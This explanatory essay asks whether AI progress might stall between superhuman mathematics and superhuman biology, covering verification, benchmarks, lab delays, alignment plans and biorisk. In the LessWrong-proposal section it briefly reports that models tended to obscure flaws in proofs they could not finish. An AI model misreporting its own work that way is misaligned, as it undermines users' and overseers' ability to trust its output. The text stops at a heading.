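# Whether AI progress is likely to plateau between superhuman mathematics and superhuman biology

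## What the question asks and why it matters

Mathematics is one of the fields where AI has improved fastest. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. Ten months later another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists both results, along with several later claims that other mathematicians have yet to check. Progress in experimental biology has been slower. Much of that work happens in wet labs, where people physically handle biological materials and an experiment can take weeks.

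AI may therefore surpass the best mathematicians while the best biologists still outperform it. That period could be short or last many years, and AI progress could stall during it. People who work on AI safety care which of these happens, because mathematical ability might help them make advanced AI safe, while biological ability might help someone cause a pandemic.

### A lag and a plateau

Talk of a "plateau" between mathematics and biology confuses a lag with a plateau. The lag is the time between AI becoming superhuman in mathematics, at date *t*<sub>M</sub>, and becoming superhuman in biology, at date *t*<sub>B</sub>, so its length is *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>M</sub>. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human specialists at a stated set of tasks. A plateau is a period in which the capability of the best AI systems stops rising, or rises far more slowly than before. The length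 of the lag does not determine how fast capability rises between the two dates.

Two timelines, both invented, show the difference.

| Year | A lag without a plateau | A lag with a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI surpasses the best mathematicians at proving stated claims | AI surpasses the best mathematicians at proving stated claims |
| 2028 | AI surpasses the best biologists at analysing data | New models are hardly better than those of 2027 at anything |
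| 2030 | AI chooses experiments better than the heads of leading laboratories | Progress is still flat |
| 2031 | AI matches good technicians in the wet lab | A new training method restarts progress |
| 2032 | AI surpasses the best biologists in the wet lab | AI surpasses the best biologists in the wet lab |

The lag is five years in both columns. In 2029, an observer who checked only whether AI had overtaken the best mathematicians at proofs and the best biologists in the wet lab would find the same result in either case. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to check whether new models were still improving. Without a plateau, each new model gets visibly closer to superhuman biology. During a plateau there are few such signs, and a new method could end it with little warning.

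*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay written after the 2025 Olympiad result, forecasts a long lag without a plateau. It predicts that mathematical ability will keep rising quickly and fairly continuously, with local slowdowns of perhaps a year or two. It considers a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible for tasks where real-world feedback is slow or expensive. Much of biology fits that description, but the essay compares mathematics with white-collar work in general and gives no figure for biology. It also assumes away the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. A commenter replied that the forecast might depend heavily on this assumption, since AI that is superhuman at every easily checked task could probably speed up a good deal of AI research.

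### Which mathematics, and which biology

When AI becomes superhuman in mathematics depends on which kind of mathematics one means. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a general template for such predictions: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. According to the article, most of the public debate has been about which versions of that sentence are true. For the comparison with biology, the most important detail to specify is the kind of task.

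Contest problems are the easiest kind to define precisely. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) notes that they typically have a single final answer that a computer can score. Their setters also know that a gifted student can solve them in a few hours.

Stated research problems are harder. A mathematician has written down a precise claim that has no published proof, and the AI system has to prove or refute it. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less and had kept the proofs off the internet so that an AI system could not look them up. Many of the ten were lemmas, intermediate steps toward larger theorems, and were too small to publish alone.

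Research also involves choosing questions and building theories. Abouzaid and colleagues hold that this work includes most of the important parts of modern research, and they illustrate this with the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional shapes. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how such objects change. *First Proof* deliberately leaves this work out because proving a stated claim is the easiest stage of research to measure.

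Even a very bold forecast can leave out theory building. The essay on superhuman math AI calls a system "vastly superhuman" if, roughly, it can take a problem from a person and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal one in ten years. Such a system would transform mathematics, but someone would still have to supply the problem, and one commenter reported hearing from mathematicians that deciding what to prove is the real bottleneck.

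Biological expertise is more mixed, because part of it is physical. The most bookish part is knowing what biologists have established and working out from a description why a laboratory procedure failed. A second part is data analysis, which means drawing correct conclusions from existing measurements, such as gene sequences or microscope images. A third is choosing experiments, which requires judging which of many possible tests would best distinguish between rival explanations, given limited money and time. The last is getting results in a wet lab, where a sound plan can fail for reasons that no paper records. Success there draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

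Three levels of mathematics and four of biology make twelve comparisons, and the answer depends on which one is used. Biology may have come first in some of them, and the lag may be zero or less when biological knowledge is compared with stated research problems in mathematics. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* evaluated 27 large language models on eight sets of biology questions and found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored twice as high as virology experts on the text questions of a difficult virology test. In February 2026, by Liu's account, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still solving only about five or six of the ten *First Proof* questions. However, a test score is weak evidence that a model would give good advice during a real experiment, and the experts who took the test were not necessarily the best in the world.

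The question is most interesting when it compares solving stated research problems in mathematics with producing wet-lab results in biology, because a lag of many years is easiest to believe between those two. AI could plausibly master building theories and choosing experiments at about the same time, since both depend on judgement about what is worth doing. The choice of level also matters less if AI moves quickly from one level to the next. If it went from proving stated claims to building theories within a year, the date for superhuman mathematics would be nearly the same at either level. The levels of biology are probably further apart, because the last one requires equipment, materials and physical work.

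### How frontier models learn, and what a benchmark measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Its developer builds it in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and tunes those numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next. The model learns facts and patterns of argument from both mathematics and biology this way. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure assigns a reward to each attempt, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics the score can be a verifiable reward, which a computer calculates by checking whether the answer is right. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof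 combined reinforcement learning with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *The Agentic Researcher* records that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 Olympiad problems.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The result is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right, often beside the share that human specialists get right, and it describes performance only on those tasks under those conditions. Convenience affects which tasks are included. Every answer in FrontierMath, a set of several hundred expert-level problems, is a number or a symbolic expression, and Abouzaid and colleagues point out that this makes the problems suitable for both automatic grading and reinforcement learning. Abilities that are easy to train thus tend to be easy to measure, so a collection of benchmark scores can make a model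 look more capable than it is. Proofs usually need human graders, which limits the scale of a test. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the formal successor to the ten questions, graded four systems. Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best scores are too high to tell models apart. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They found that many biology tasks no longer provide information about the newest models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Flat scores on a saturated benchmark are therefore poor evidence of a plateau.

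### The window that people hope to use

Interest in a gap after superhuman mathematics comes largely from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some alignment researchers work on theory, looking for exact definitions and for proofs about how learning systems behave. They would gain a great deal from a machine that proves theorems on request.

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2024, predicted that within months models would be able to write nearly superhuman proofs in Lean but would be comparatively poor at planning long projects. During that window, a researcher could consult the equivalent of a brilliant doctoral student at any hour, and the scarce skill would be asking good questions. The post estimated that the field had two or three months to prepare. It recommended that researchers agree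 on formal definitions of what they study and that each list 100 to 1,000 questions in advance. It also recommended accepting only formally verified proofs, because most models of the time tended to obscure the flaws in proofs they could not finish.

The timetable proved too short. OpenAI's gold-medal result at the Olympiad came seven months later, with proofs in ordinary language, and Liu's examples of Lean-checked solutions to open problems date from 2026. One commenter had thought from the start that the window could last several years, because there was little evidence that reasoning models at the time had generalised beyond mathematics and code. Preparation was also slow. The post's author, an undergraduate, found that the Lean community had not formalised most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria, and the project soon grew too large for one person.

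A second proposal followed on LessWrong in May 2026. It predicts that by the first quarter of 2027 an AI model will settle almost any well-specified mathematical problem more efficiently than nearly every human expert, but that automating AI research will take longer. It cites median forecasts of June 2028 for an automated programmer and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, which leaves a gap of fifteen to twenty-one months after the end of March 2027. During that gap, on this view, people's ability to verify and understand AI systems would grow faster than the systems' ability to do AI research. The proposal is to spend heavily in that time on software that turns loosely worded safety questions into exact specifications, better tools for drawing proofs out of models, and organisations able to convert more than $100 million of computing into mathematics relevant to safety.

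Both plans have AI prove stated claims and leave the choice of claims mostly to people. Critics doubt that this would achieve much. One critic of the May 2026 proposal replied that almost no well-defined mathematical problems now exist whose solutions would help much with advanced AI, because reducing a real problem to exact mathematics is usually most of the work of solving it. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post about the mood in university departments, similarly complained that many problems in alignment theory are either ill-defined or too hard. For instance, researchers want an account of what would follow if a logically false statement were true, but nobody can prove theorems about such an account until someone decides what properties it should have. Defenders respond that fast AI proofs would let a theorist test a definition quickly by working out its consequences.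 That seems right, but the gain depends on how much of a theorist's time now goes into proofs, and neither side offers a measurement.

Funders have nevertheless supported semi-automated alignment research. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the nonprofit Resolution says the grant includes a base of $108 million for its programme of theory and experiments, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

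In the first proposal, the window closes when AI becomes good at long-term planning, and in the second, when AI automates AI research. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) makes a separate argument about biology, starting from the claim that no scientist today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI that speeds up biology would bring that knowledge nearer even if every model refused to help with weapons, because nobody can advance the science while keeping only its dangerous parts unknown. Protection strong enough to remove the risk would come later, if it came at all. On this argument, the danger begins to grow when AI starts to speed up biological research. If AI were superhuman at proofs but mediocre at biology, the theorists would have the machine they want before that point.

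Several commenters disputed the argument. They said that AI might speed up defences as much as attacks, as when programmers use it to fix software flaws before anyone exploits them, and that developers could steer it towards monitoring for outbreaks. Another commenter answered that defenders are not assured of the same advantage in biology, where they must protect every living body and ecosystem. That difference is real, so the comparison with software offers little reassurance.

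The danger could also arrive well before superhuman biology. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom AI tools help most. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so expertise alone does not seem to lead to them. The worry is about people who have the motive but lack the training. Help with knowledge and troubleshooting might matter more to them than any discovery beyond the reach of the best biologists. It may therefore make sense for a developer to set its capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, far below superhuman performance.

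## Why biology might come later than mathematics

Most theoretical arguments for a lag start from the difficulty of testing ideas in biology. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, whereas a biologist with a new hypothesis usually has to grow cells or animals, wait, and interpret a result that may be ambiguous. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers can verify candidate solutions at negligible cost in mathematics, while each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Cost, delay and ambiguity hold back learning in different ways, and people who doubt the lag have a different answer to each. Two other arguments for a lag concern what biologists have never recorded and how complicated living things are.

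### Checking an answer

With proofs in Lean, reinforcement learning repeats a loop of four steps:

1. Attempt: the model receives a stated claim and writes, say, 16 different proofs of it.
2. Check: Lean goes through each proof and accepts or rejects it.
3. Reward: an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected proof earns 0.
4. Update: the training program compares each reward with the average for the group, then adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

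In the simplest version, the size of each adjustment depends on how far the attempt's reward is from the average. If 2 of the 16 proofs pass, the average reward is 0.125, so each success is 0.875 above it and each failure only 0.125 below. If 12 pass, the average is 0.75, so each failure is 0.75 below it and training pushes against it much harder. If none pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that claim.

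Lean can also show where a proof goes wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that adds a reward for each tactic, a single command that carries the proof forward. A failed proof can then earn some credit for the sound steps before its first error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. It contrasts automatic checking with an older approach, in which developers build a model of what people prefer and train against it.

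Now suppose the task is to name a drug that makes a certain type of liver cell produce less of some protein. The model can write 16 suggestions as quickly as it wrote 16 proofs, and the update works in the same way. But for every suggestion, somebody has to culture cells, treat them and measure the protein before there is a reward to train on. The measurement may also be wrong, in which case the update can make the model more likely to suggest a drug that doesn't work.

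Jason Wei argues more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Formal proofs have the first four. They lack the fifth because a proof either passes or fails, but averaging over many examples gives a graded score. Many biological hypotheses have only the first. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test.

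Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of those were easy to check. But he also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. He states the law as a strict proportion, which nobody can test because there is no unit for how checkable a task is.

The weaker claim that easily checked tasks tend to come first fits events so far. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, finds that automation has advanced faster in the computational and formal sciences than in wet-lab biology or medicine. Publication counts are also weak evidence for it. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found that one large preprint archive listed 33.5% more mathematics papers in the first eight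 months of 2026 than a year earlier, which was 11.9% more than they expected from trends in other fields. They link the surge to AI and to the ease of checking mathematics, but their method cannot rule out other causes, and more papers need not mean more correct results.

The best objection to the checking argument starts from Wei's own observation that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key in advance. Biologists have already run an enormous number of experiments, and every recorded result could serve as an answer key. *PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on questions drawn from Tahoe-100M, a public collection of roughly 100 million measurements of single cells treated with drugs. Each question names a type of cell, a drug and a gene, and the model predicts whether the drug makes the gene more active, less active or neither.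 A computer scores the prediction against the measurement. This training improved the model's predictions for five cell lines that were absent from its training data, and also its performance on related tasks, such as identifying the treatment that caused a given response.

Some biology already fits the loop, but Wu and colleagues had to discard ambiguous measurements to get clean rewards. They counted a gene as more active only if its activity rose at least 1.5-fold with good statistical support, and as unaffected only if the change was under about 15% and there was little statistical evidence of one. They dropped everything in between, yet working biologists often have to make decisions about those cases. The original model also gave the correct answer in some of its attempts before this training, which suggests that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

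In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) attribute part of biology's slower progress to a shortage of difficult questions with checkable answers. They used a language model to extract about 345,000 such questions and their answers, mostly multiple-choice, from some 77,700 research articles. Training on questions from this set improved a model's performance on biology benchmarks by 9.12%.

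That gain is useful but modest, and the method is limited because an answer key taken from papers can reward only answers that biologists already have. Lean, by contrast, can check a proof of a claim that nobody has proved before. A superhuman biologist would have to answer questions that no answer key covers. Training on known answers may well teach methods that also work on those questions, as it does with students, but checking whether they work would take new experiments.

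### Replacing the experiment with a model

Developers can also use a second AI model to check reasoning. *SCI-PRM* (2026) describes a model that scores each step of a scientific argument, so that training can reward good reasoning as well as correct answers. On a test that included reasoning about protein functions, training with these scores gave results 14.39% better than training with a model that judged only the final answer.

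Rewarding only the answer carries a particular risk in biology. *DC-W2S* (2026) points out that a model may invent a plausible mechanism, guess the right answer and earn the full reward, and that researchers who believe the mechanism may then waste a great deal of laboratory time. Scoring every step should help, but experts are expensive, and language models acting as judges make errors that no expert has corrected. In mathematics, Lean avoids both problems by checking each step of a formal proof automatically.

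A more ambitious substitute is the virtual cell, a program that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes virtual cells as "soft" verifiers, which let a model train without waiting for physical experiments. If their predictions were accurate enough, a computer could check many biological hypotheses almost as fast as it checks proofs. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an encouraging precedent. It transformed an important scientific task, although *AutoResearch AI* notes that the task was narrow and well specified.

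Today's virtual cells are much weaker than their headline scores suggest. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, tested a standard model called GEARS on 509 genetic changes that were missing from its training data. Predicted and measured gene activity had a correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. But switching off one gene typically alters the activity of tens or hundreds of others out of thousands, so a model can score very well by predicting that nothing happens. Gao therefore subtracted the activity of untreated cells from both sides:

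*δ*<sub>predicted</sub> = *x*<sub>predicted</sub> − *x*<sub>untreated</sub>

*δ*<sub>measured</sub> = *x*<sub>measured</sub> − *x*<sub>untreated</sub>

Here *x* is the activity of all the genes and *δ* is the change that the experiment caused. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.076, while a trivial rule that always predicted the same average change reached 0.267. Retraining GEARS to predict the changes themselves raised its score to 0.179, and further corrections took it to about 0.22, still below the trivial rule. The gap was much smaller on a second dataset, where the two correlations were 0.877 and 0.548, and Gao warns that such scores depend heavily on how one defines the change.

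*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, and found that the complex models did not consistently beat linear methods. In one test on cells from unfamiliar donors, every model's predicted changes had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured changes, but the predicted and actual lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped by only about 35%. So even a correlation between changes, the stricter measure Gao recommends, can make a model look better than it is.

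A poor simulator does more damage when it supplies the rewards for training an AI than when researchers use it to shortlist experiments. Researchers will notice when the experiments fail, but training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, including answers that the simulator wrongly scores highly. Simulators should improve as data accumulate, but McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, argues that nobody can build a good virtual cell by computation alone, because biologists first need to learn much more from real cells. On that view, biologists will have to run a great many experiments before simulators can eventually save them many.

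### How many checks fit into a year

A computer that takes 10 seconds to check a proof can complete about 3.15 million checks in a year, one after another, while a laboratory whose experiments each take two weeks can complete 26 in sequence.

| Type of check | Checks per year, one at a time | Checks per year, 1,000 in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| A proof, 10 seconds | 3.15 million | 3.15 billion |
| An experiment, 24 hours | 365 | 365,000 |
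| An experiment, two weeks | 26 | 26,000 |

A simple biology experiment can realistically take two weeks. According to McCarty, copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine part of molecular biology, takes up to a week by itself. Human cells divide only about once a day, and animal experiments can take months.

The usual reply is that laboratories can run more experiments at once, and that automation will make this cheaper. This is partly right, because a modern screen can test thousands of genetic changes together. One that Gao used covered 2,049 conditions, so 26,000 a year may be a large underestimate of the measurements available.

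Running experiments in parallel does not, however, increase the number of rounds. A thousand simultaneous two-week experiments give the model more evidence per update, but still allow only 26 updates a year. A research project is limited in the same way when each experiment depends on the last, so ten two-week experiments take 20 weeks however many robots the laboratory owns.

A laboratory has to shorten the experiment to get more rounds. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes a San Francisco start-up called Capable, which announced a laboratory that can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours, which would allow 365 rounds a year. The company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby to reach that speed. By Blekhman's count, only one of the platform's six modules was AI.

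Some biological delays can also be shortened. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a species that doubles in 9.4 minutes. Researchers can save less time when the delay is part of what they are studying. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a treatment affects old mice has to wait for the mice to age.

### Noise

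Lean needs to check a proof only once. Biological measurements vary from one cell, animal or patient to the next, so researchers usually have to compare groups. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of samples needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16*σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread, and *δ* is now the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

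If a treatment shifts the average result by half a standard deviation, then *δ* = 0.5*σ*, and *n* ≈ 16 / 0.25 = 64 samples per group. With a treated and an untreated group, the researchers need about 128 samples to answer one yes-or-no question, and they will still miss a real effect of that size one time in five. If each of the 26,000 parallel slots in the earlier example held one sample, the laboratory could answer about 200 such questions a year. Halving the effect quadruples the number of samples needed, and an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation needs 1,600 per group.

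By the same formula, larger effects need fewer samples. If *δ* is twice *σ*, the formula gives only four samples per group, although it is rough at such small numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell whether they work at all. Treatments with large effects move faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did when regulators approved them in nine months. Better ideas would therefore need fewer samples. But a system must already be good at biology before it can reliably pick out the ideas with large effects, so this probably speeds up the end of the lag more than the beginning.

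Training also tolerates random error better than a clinical trial does. If a reward is wrong one time in five, a correct answer still earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.2, so over enough attempts the updates push in the right direction. Errors that are always in the same direction are more harmful, because averaging cannot remove them. One common source is batch effects, which are differences between sets of samples caused by the day, the equipment or the laboratory instead of the biology. A model trained on such data may learn to predict which laboratory a sample came from. *VCWorld* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists batch effects among the things that limit virtual cells.

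### What nobody has measured or written down

A computer can generate new mathematical problems and check the solutions itself, but biological data have to come from outside the computer, and they have large gaps. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have no known function. McCarty notes that biologists cannot reliably predict whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will produce a working protein in *E. coli* until they try it.

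Amodei thinks the shortage is mainly of high-quality data. He once collected large amounts of data on proteins, and he recalls that the measurements were noisy and did not show which cells the proteins came from, where in the cell they had been, or what stage of its life the cell was in. More intelligence would not recover those missing details.

Some of the shortage comes from poor selection of training data, which developers can correct without running new experiments. Hsu and colleagues compared the topics in training datasets with those of recent biology papers. Computational biology made up about 45% of the papers but under 1% of the biology questions in one dataset drawn from textbooks. Botany made up 0.6% of the papers and nearly 16% of the questions.

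Existing records may also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that is now the best-known tool for editing genes. Scientists first noticed it in the 1980s, but they took about another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. An AI system that had read the whole literature might make several such connections today, though nobody knows how many remain. Hindsight also makes the CRISPR connection look easier than it was, and researchers still had to show in the laboratory that the idea worked.

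Tacit knowledge is harder to find in any dataset. McCarty repeats a story from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. It took Rodriques's laboratory six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques concluded that a robot would need to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't be there, and that people will probably stay closely involved until robots can do this. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports a related weakness in language models, which answer factual questions well but struggle with the detailed procedures for growing particular tissues, partly because they lack a deep understanding of physical and time constraints in the laboratory.

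SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models can do in biology, has found reasons to doubt that tacit knowledge is such a barrier. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, which Donoughe wrote as he stepped down as director of its AI group, reports that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He concludes that expert tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, but calls this an empirical question that SecureBio is still studying.

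Donoughe gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large these errors are. The gasket story partly supports him, because nobody had the knowledge at first, and once the laboratory had solved the puzzle, Rodriques could explain the answer in a sentence. A model that had read thousands of similar accounts might suggest in the first week that someone check the gasket. But the story also supports the other side, because somebody still had to look into the dish. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker reason to expect a lag in advice and planning than in physical work.

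### The complexity of living systems

Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from people (such as laws and unwillingness to change), and the laws of physics. He thinks the first three are the main limits in biology and are closely related. Constraints from people become important later, when a treatment reaches clinical trials.

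He uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are so unpredictable or tangled that a much greater intelligence would predict them only slightly better. His simplest example is the motion of three bodies under gravity, which is generally chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting positions soon ruin a forecast. In biology, so many chemical reactions affect one another that it is hard to isolate the effect of changing one thing. McCarty describes an experiment in which scientists deleted a major gene, Akt1, in mice. About 40% died as newborns, while the other 60% survived and appeared entirely normal.

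Interactions also multiply the number of things to test. The 4,400 protein-coding genes of *E. coli* form about 9.7 million pairs and 14 billion groups of three. At 26,000 experiments a year, testing each pair once would take more than 370 years. A single mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, but biology has few general laws that allow one result to cover so many.

Amodei replies that the most important discoveries are those that overcome biology's complexity. He estimates that there is about one a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living systems, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR. He says these together arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than the number of experiments. He also imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments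 and invents new methods, so the complaint that AI cannot improve bad data would no longer apply.

He guesses that such AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of compressing a century into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He calls these estimates guesses, and his company sells AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace* thought him too cautious, asking how anyone could be confident that so much extra intellectual labour would find no way around the bottlenecks. McCarty, by contrast, expects progress on many of them to depend on better laboratory methods. The commenter is right that the delays are not permanent, but a way around them would still need testing, and the tests would run at the old speed until it worked.

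### Expertise and the pace of discovery

Amodei's list concerns how quickly an AI could make discoveries in biology, not when AI will become superhuman at it. Amodei assumes from the start an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in biology. Slow-growing cells would hold it back, but they hold back human biologists too, so an AI system could surpass the best human biologists while discoveries still arrived slowly.

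Blekhman's case against rapid acceleration is likewise about pace. He relies on Amdahl's law, a principle from engineering that limits how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, *s* is the speed-up in that share, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole project. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, and AI does them 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.05 times faster. The other 95% of the time goes to things like breeding mice, recruiting patients and waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant. To make a project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of it.

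Amodei's tenfold estimate could still be right, because Amdahl's law applies to the length of one project, while he is estimating the number of discoveries across a whole field. That number can rise without any project finishing sooner if more projects run at once and fewer of them pursue bad ideas. Laboratory capacity would then become the scarce resource. A commenter under Blekhman's essay observed that if AI produces candidates faster than laboratories can test them, the ranking of candidates will increasingly determine which ones laboratories test. Skill at choosing experiments would therefore become more valuable.

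The lag depends on whether AI can learn what the best biologists know, and they too learned from slow, noisy feedback. A biologist who ran two-week experiments one after another for 40 years would complete 1,040 of them. An AI system that learned as much from each experiment as a person does would not need millions of checks, and it could study the results of every laboratory at once. Current reinforcement learning methods rely on large numbers of scored attempts. The checking argument is strong as long as that remains true, but a more efficient way of learning would make it much weaker.

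It also applies more to some kinds of biological work than to others. Questions about established knowledge have answer keys, and data analysis happens on a computer, so there is little reason to expect a long lag in either. Training a model to choose experiments is harder. Donoughe notes that running an experiment can show whether a prediction about it was right, but that the value of a new idea or research direction usually becomes clear only much later. Mathematicians who build theories face a similar delay, since Lean cannot check whether a definition is worth having.

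Wet-lab results also require physical work, though robots may not have to do it. Amodei suggests that AI could tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. If results obtained with human hands count, AI could become superhuman at producing them before any machine can do lab tasks such as spotting an oily film in a dish.

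## Why the gap might be short, and whether progress jumps

The checking argument assumes that AI has to learn each field from that field's own feedback. If skill carried over between fields, a model could learn to reason well on easily checked mathematical problems and then need much less biological data, so the lag might be short even though experiments remained slow. The lag might also be short because the best human biologists are easier to beat than they seem, or because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Ability could also jump suddenly, which could make the lag shorter or longer.

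### A common core of reasoning

In online conversations in 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, debated how far an AI's skill in one field carries over to others. They wanted to know whether an AI that excelled at mathematics would also be dangerous, but most of the argument applies equally to whether it would excel at biology.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought that difficult intellectual tasks overlap in a similar way. People prove theorems with the same reasoning their ancestors used to make handaxes and deal with one another, so a machine that learned the deep parts of that reasoning from mathematics would have much of what it needed in other fields. He pointed out that the brain has a region for vision but none for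 designing cars, yet people design them. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that abilities would generalise widely across subjects, and GPT-3 generalised even more widely than he had argued, with a simpler design.

Ngo imagined an AI that learns only to prove theorems, perhaps by practising against another AI that sets them. He expected that it could become far better than any person at proofs without learning to pursue goals in the outside world. It might understand only mathematics, though more deeply than people do, or it might also understand a few sciences. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know how reasoning works will imagine abilities to be more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make separate abilities look like one. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never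 heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear.

Yudkowsky also conceded that theorem proving might come first. He could imagine a "shallow" system that proved a famous open conjecture by memorising an enormous number of proof patterns and searching through them, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. In a later conversation, Ngo predicted that shallow methods would be enough for mathematics, as they were for the board game Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go.

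That concession matters for the lag, because if AI masters mathematics by shallow means, the common core gives no reason to expect biology to follow quickly. Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed what makes science harder than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, which a prover of theorems can ignore, and design experiments that would distinguish between those hypotheses. Ngo answered that contact with the real world comes in degrees, since some physics is barely separable from mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI which only analysed data from other people's experiments would lack an important part of active science. In biology, data analysis should therefore follow mathematics sooner than experiment design does.

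Yudkowsky still expected the sequence to be fast. He thought it would be odd for AI to spend a long time able to hold humanlike conversations and run its own company but not very good at science. He guessed that AI would be roughly as capable as people for less than five years.

The leading systems since then look more general than the one Ngo imagined. AlphaProof was a specialised prover, but the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad were language models. Such models also answer biology questions well. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view, but it doesn't show that practice at mathematics made them better at biology, because pretraining exposed them to both subjects. Statistical tests for a common factor have the same problem. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model, give only one of them extra practice at proofs, and compare how well they choose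 experiments.

### What people find hard

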